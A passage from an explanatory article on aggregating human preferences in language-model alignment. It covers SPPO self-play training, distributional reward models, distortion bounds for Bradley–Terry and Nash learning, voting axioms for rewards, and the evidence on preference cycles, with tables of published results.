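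Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a simpler update, in which the policy competes only against its current self:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

The table shows this update for the original five raters, with η = 2 and equal starting probabilities.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
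| 1 | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | <1% |

B gains most at first because it always beats C. As C becomes rare, B loses that advantage and A overtakes it. A reward model trained once on the initial answers would keep favoring B, but retraining it on fresh answers would also shift the reward toward A.

For a real language model, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) approximates the update with a squared loss:

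$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} \;=\; \left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \;-\; \eta\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

An answer should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer than half. Each answer has its own target, whereas DPO and IPO constrain only the gap between two answers.

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts per round. The model generated five answers per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

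| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 characters |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 characters |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 characters |

SPPO kept improving while the others stalled or declined, but cycles probably explain little of the difference. IPO with fresh answers also approximates a Nash equilibrium in theory, yet it did worst. IPO beat SPPO when PairRM itself judged the final models, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM favoring long answers. SPPO's advantage therefore seems to come from a loss that makes the model exploit PairRM less, rather than from getting closer to the equilibrium. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, since a separately published DPO model, trained from the same starting point with PairRM, reached 26.4%. A follow-up, *S-SPPO* (2026),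 adjusts the targets based on how similar two answers are in meaning.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Another option is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that represent this distribution either as an average and a spread or as a probability for each of several fixed values. A wide distribution suggests that the verdict depends on what they call "hidden context", which is anything that affects the verdict but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

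The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The data given to the reward models didn't include which of the two a rater had judged. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
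|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the 1st percentile means judging an answer by nearly its worst plausible score. The improvement came from this caution, since using the distribution's average did worse than using an ordinary single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rewards, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. A cautious reward also favors answers that nobody strongly dislikes, even more than the Borda count does.

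A developer who knows which rater gave each verdict can fit separate rewards for different raters or groups. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) surveys several methods for doing this. Some cluster the raters and fit a reward model to each cluster. Poddar and colleagues infer a hidden description of each user from their choices. Chen and colleagues place users in a shared space of preferences, so that a few choices are enough to describe a new user.

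With separate rewards, a chatbot could give A to the first group of raters and B to the second. This requires data from each user, and raters who contribute only one comparison can't be clustered. If everyone has to get the same policy, the developer still needs a rule for combining the rewards. One rule maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. If an answer earns 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A gives the groups 2 and 0 points and B gives them 1 and 2, so this rule selects B. The rule assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which comparisons can't establish.

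### How much average welfare can training lose?

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a college-admissions chatbot to illustrate a more basic problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers welfare by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average welfare rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer without the information. A Bradley–Terry reward therefore scores the answer with it lower, and the Nash policy leaves it out too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average welfare from comparisons alone, which is one reason to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer.

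Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter κ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is

$$\text{distortion} \;=\; \max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

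For example, suppose κ = 4.6, so a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. About 19% of users value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins half its comparisons, because its supporters choose it almost every time and the majority often chooses it by chance. Every other pair is also split evenly. All the answers therefore have the same win rate, even though A's average value is 0.19 and each other answer's is 0.08.

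Because of cases like this, if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 2.34 for κ = 4.6. Nash learning achieves this bound whatever the mix of pairs, the reference policy or the limit on KL divergence, so its policy always has at least 43% of the best achievable average value. Training on a Bradley–Terry reward has a higher distortion. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at most the square of the bound, or 5.5 for κ = 4.6. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with κ. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

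The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the policy writes. Nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy hardly ever writes, and the KL limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves two other answers, whose rewards mostly reflect how they did against the first one, and training can favor the much worse one. It is an open question whether the welfare loss can be this large when the compared answers come from the reference policy. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much welfare a typical training run loses.

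### Rules a reward should obey

Voting theorists also judge rules by whether they satisfy certain basic requirements, called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to rewards:

- **Pareto optimality**: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it must get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must follow that ranking.

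In the example with five raters, the Bradley–Terry reward violates the second rule because the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the rewards give B, A, C. If each answer's score can be set independently, the reward satisfies the first rule. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's fixed features, can violate both rules. Changing the weights to fit one pair also changes the scores of other pairs. In their proof, all raters agree on how to order two nearly identical answers, but the weights that best fit the larger differences between other answers put these two in the wrong order. The same happens with other convex losses, even if every rater provides a complete ranking.

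Training on majority verdicts restores the second rule but not the first. To satisfy both, Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule. Their method is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. It puts the answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes in first place if at least one of these rankings has it there, then fills the remaining places in the same way.

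They present this as theory, not as a better training method. It requires the majority's preference on every pair, which sparse datasets don't provide, and developers normally train the features along with the final weights. Researchers have since looked for more practical versions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that breaks the two rules less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both rules.

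### The case for a single reward

A single reward is simple and takes little compute, since each answer needs only one evaluation. It also generalizes from sparse comparisons to similar answers. Preference models generalize too, however, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence from Munos and colleagues that predicting comparisons directly can be more accurate.

Defenders can also argue that cycles are too rare to matter. The evidence on this is thin, because most of it concerns something other than people judging a chatbot's answers:

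- *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if every rater's ranking is random. With three raters and three answers, the chance is 1 in 18. But real rankings aren't random, since most people prefer a clear answer to a garbled one.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark when measures such as accuracy, speed and output length "voted" on language models. These are conflicting criteria, not people.
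- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on cycles that its authors constructed by switching criteria from one pair to the next.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies cycles in language models' own choices and explains them as a mixture of several consistent rankings.

Even if cycles are rare, a single reward can still misrepresent ordinary disagreement. The five raters' majority preferences formed a consistent order, and the Pell Grant example involves only two options, so neither example contains a cycle.

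Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, measured how well a widely used reward model reflects divided opinion. For 150 pairs of answers, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates was 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer and 0.57 on questions with several acceptable answers, such as which season is best. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators were guessing at other people's preferences and only 44 of the pairs came from questions with a single correct answer.

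Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the reward model with an offset in the loss for each pair. They had Llama 3 70B judge the pair ten times and made the offset larger when its verdicts agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 on questions with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. The single reward now reflected disagreement somewhat better without new human judgments, although the simulated raters may not disagree about the same things as real people.
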